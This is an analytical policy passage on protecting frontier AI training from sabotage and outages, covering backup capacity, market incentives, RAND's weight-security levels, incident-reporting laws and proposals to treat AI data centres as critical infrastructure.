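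Attestation is most useful when an operator suspects tampering, because it can test thousands of chips in place instead of removing them all. It can't find a worn-out chip, or a fault in software that the maker approved. IAPS also worries about tampering with cables, cooling and power systems, most of which have no equivalent test. The check takes little time, but customers often use it with encryption of the data inside the chip, which can slow the work. Anthropic considered studying whether it could use such encryption throughout model development, but chose other projects.

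Spare equipment shortens the wait after something essential breaks, and operators can reduce its cost by sharing it. If ten sites share one spare, each pays a tenth of the price. If each site has a 1 per cent chance of needing the spare in a given year, and breakdowns are unrelated, the chance that two or more need it in the same year is about 0.4 per cent. A coordinated attack on several of the sites would make the breakdowns related, and all but one of the sites attacked would have to wait for a replacement.

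*Securing the Stack* describes a fully fault-tolerant design as one that duplicates the entire system, including power, cooling and the AI chips. An idle copy of a $2 billion data centre would cost $400 million a year if it lasted five years. If the original were out of action for 198 days, as the Gulf sites had been by mid-September, the lost computing would be worth about $217 million. The copy therefore wouldn't pay for itself even if such an outage happened every year, unless the delay cost the owner far more than the lost computing. It makes more sense to use a second cluster for experiments or customers and free it for the interrupted work in an emergency.

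Extra capacity is also hard to get. The American Security Project, a think tank, estimates that by 2030 the United States needs at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI computing, compared with $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. As of May 2026, about 60 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 had stalled, and the think tank considers electricity the main constraint.

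A second power line is much cheaper than a second site. A line that cost $20 million and lasted 20 years would pay for itself at the same data centre by preventing about one day of outage a year. It would have to follow a different route and come from a different part of the grid, or a single fire could cut both lines.

A second data vendor reduces the delay when the first one fails, because it already knows what the developer wants. But the developer has to train two sets of contractors, may lose a discount for large orders, and shares its plans with another company. If each vendor has a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, using two raises the chance of at least one breach to almost 10 per cent. A developer that worries more about secrecy than delay might reasonably stay with one.

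### Do markets already protect availability?

Banerjee and Aarne claim that markets already protect availability because outages reduce revenue and drive customers away. But customers only use deployed models, so this reasoning doesn't apply directly to sabotage that delays models still in development.

Serving customers and training a model are vulnerable to sabotage in different ways. A developer runs many copies of a finished model, so if one machine breaks, another can answer the customer, but a training run usually needs its whole cluster at once. Customers complain within minutes if a chatbot stops working, but nobody outside the company will notice that a training run is 1 per cent slow. A developer that is short of chips may even take some from training to keep serving customers.

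The incentive to keep customers also protects training where training and customer services share a building, a power supply or a login system. It protects research code much less, which researchers change constantly and customers never use. ByteDance said the interference in 2024 didn't affect its online business.

Companies have a commercial incentive to keep training runs going because idle chips are expensive, so ByteDance, Meta and Google have built software that detects failures and restarts runs within minutes. Banerjee and Aarne are therefore probably right about breakdowns that are frequent and easy to see. Their argument is weaker for hidden sabotage, because a company that has never detected any can't tell how much it is losing. It is also weaker for rare disasters, because a manager who pays for a backup site may see no benefit for years, while a competitor spends the same money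 on more chips.

IAPS argues that firms tend to underinvest in security because they bear only part of what a breach costs society. Suppose a measure costs $2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of an attack by one percentage point. If an attack would cost the company $100 million, the measure saves the company only $1 million a year on average, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it. If the attack would also cost other people $150 million, the average saving to the company and others combined is $2.5 million a year, which is more than the measure costs.

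This argument seems stronger for theft than for delay. IAPS mentions harm to national security and to competitors, and a stolen model can cause both. If sabotage delays a model, the developer and its investors bear most of the loss, and competitors may benefit. People who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome the delay.

A small supplier can cause far larger losses than it has a financial reason to prevent. When LiteLLM mishandled an exposed key, for example, its users had to do much of the clean-up. Contracts could make the supplier bear some of the cost, although a small company may not be able to pay.

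*The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers have commercial reasons to protect themselves against competitors, criminals and insiders, but can't guard the electricity grid or the water supply, which lie outside the company. A developer could pay for backup power, but it would be paying to make up for weaknesses that others are responsible for.

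Other industries offer only indirect evidence. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies and industry groups set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. They were mostly worried about harm to the public, and their belief doesn't establish that AI developers neglect the reliability of their own training.

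### What RAND's security levels measure

Companies and governments often describe AI security in terms of five levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The levels rank developers by the attackers they could probably stop from stealing a model's weights:

- Level 1 covers amateurs.
- Level 2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort.
- Level 3 covers criminal gangs and insiders.
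- Level 4 covers routine operations by leading state hacking agencies.
- Level 5 covers those agencies' highest-priority operations.

According to ARI, the RAND researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights. Limited access, insider-threat programmes and hardware checks would make many of these thefts harder, and would also help against sabotage. But a scale for rating protection against theft need not measure how quickly a developer can restart a run, whether it has spare equipment or how long it could manage without a supplier. A developer could reach level 5 on it and still lose a year if its only data centre burned down.

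Protection against theft can make recovery harder. RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, but surviving a fire requires a copy far from the cluster. Limits on outgoing data also slow backups. If a developer allowed only one gigabit a second to leave the building, a 5-terabyte checkpoint would take about 11 hours to send, so the developer could send a copy every day but not every hour. Encrypting the distant copy makes it less useful to thieves, provided the developer keeps the key apart from that copy and somewhere a fire at the cluster wouldn't destroy it.

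### Laws and incident reporting

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring developers to protect their training clusters. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty doesn't mention delay, but measures that keep intruders out of a cluster would also reduce that risk.

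The Act's duty to report serious incidents is less relevant, because the law defines them by harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. A developer that lost a month of training to an intruder might have nothing to report under that definition. The EU's separate NIS2 directive, which covers cloud and data-centre operators among others, does count severe disruption of services and financial loss. It would apply more clearly to a company that rents out a cluster than to one that trains its models on its own machines.

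When IAPS reviewed the rules, most AI companies in the United States had no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI didn't notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it concluded that the attacker acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. The American Security Project says that, without mandatory reporting, physical intrusions at data centres rarely become known.

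A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, could require AI companies to report some sabotage. It requires covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, including those that disrupt business operations or cause a serious loss of availability. Sabotage that stopped a large training run might therefore qualify, but a small slowdown probably wouldn't. The law leaves the government to define which companies are covered, and IAPS wants the definition to include AI data centres. In an August 2026 proposal, ARI still treated reporting by the AI sector as something the president would have to bring about.

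The federal framework that Anthropic (2026) has proposed for advanced AI wouldn't fill this gap. It would cover developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Like California's existing law, it defines catastrophic risk as a significant risk that a model will contribute to death, injury or damage, which leaves out delay to the developer's own work.

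Mandatory reporting would give governments a better idea of how often sabotage happens. IAPS thinks it could also push companies to improve their security, since they would want to avoid embarrassing reports. But the same concern might discourage them from looking hard for small slowdowns, because they would have to report any sabotage they found.

Developers already share some information voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have agreed to tell one another about threats and weaknesses. A quick warning about a malicious package could save other members an expensive clean-up. Meserole, who directs the forum, thinks governments should strengthen channels like this one instead of creating new ones, while Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a dedicated centre for AI. Existing channels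 would be quicker to use, but smaller developers and suppliers outside the forum need warnings too.

Companies also want to know that sharing won't get them into legal trouble. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026. Meserole asks for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust law.

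### Data-centre standards and critical-infrastructure status

IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. It proposes one that starts with current good practice and adds tougher levels later, up to protection against the most capable states. Governments could require the standard when they buy computing or allow chip exports, and operators could use it to reassure insurers and customers. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, but the standards for them did not exist by June 2026, according to *Securing the Stack*.

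IAPS' three neglected threats mainly concern secrecy and tampering. A standard based only on them could leave out fire protection, spare equipment and backup sites, which matter more for how soon a damaged cluster runs again.

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to get developers to adopt security standards. A law that covers every high-risk developer would provide the most security but also impose the heaviest burden. Making security a condition of government contracts would affect only companies that want those contracts. An industry certificate would be easier to accept but probably weaker, and voluntary cooperation would burden companies least but produce uneven results. The lighter options look more reasonable for delay than for theft, since developers already have a strong interest in finishing their models on time. Stricter rules are easier to justify for shared suppliers, whose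 failures can delay many companies.

Two groups want the United States to treat AI as critical infrastructure, the legal category for systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. A 2024 presidential memorandum recognises 16 such sectors. The American Security Project would add AI data centres as a seventeenth, with federal minimum standards for physical and computer security. ARI would also include developers and makers of specialised chips, which would cover more of the targets where sabotage could delay a model, such as training code and chip production.

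Either designation would give one federal agency the job of coordinating protection, and could help with threats that companies can't handle alone, such as attacks on the grid. But both proposals are mainly meant to keep AI available to the government and essential services. If electricity ran short after an attack, officials would probably supply data centres that support hospitals before those training new models.

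A designation is also far from certain. Advocates proposed similar status for space systems and the bioeconomy, but the 2024 memorandum left both out. Officials said space was already part of many existing sectors and the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual dangers, such as poisoned data and stolen weights. Those are good reasons to treat AI differently, but delays to training are more like the fires, power cuts and equipment shortages that other industries face.
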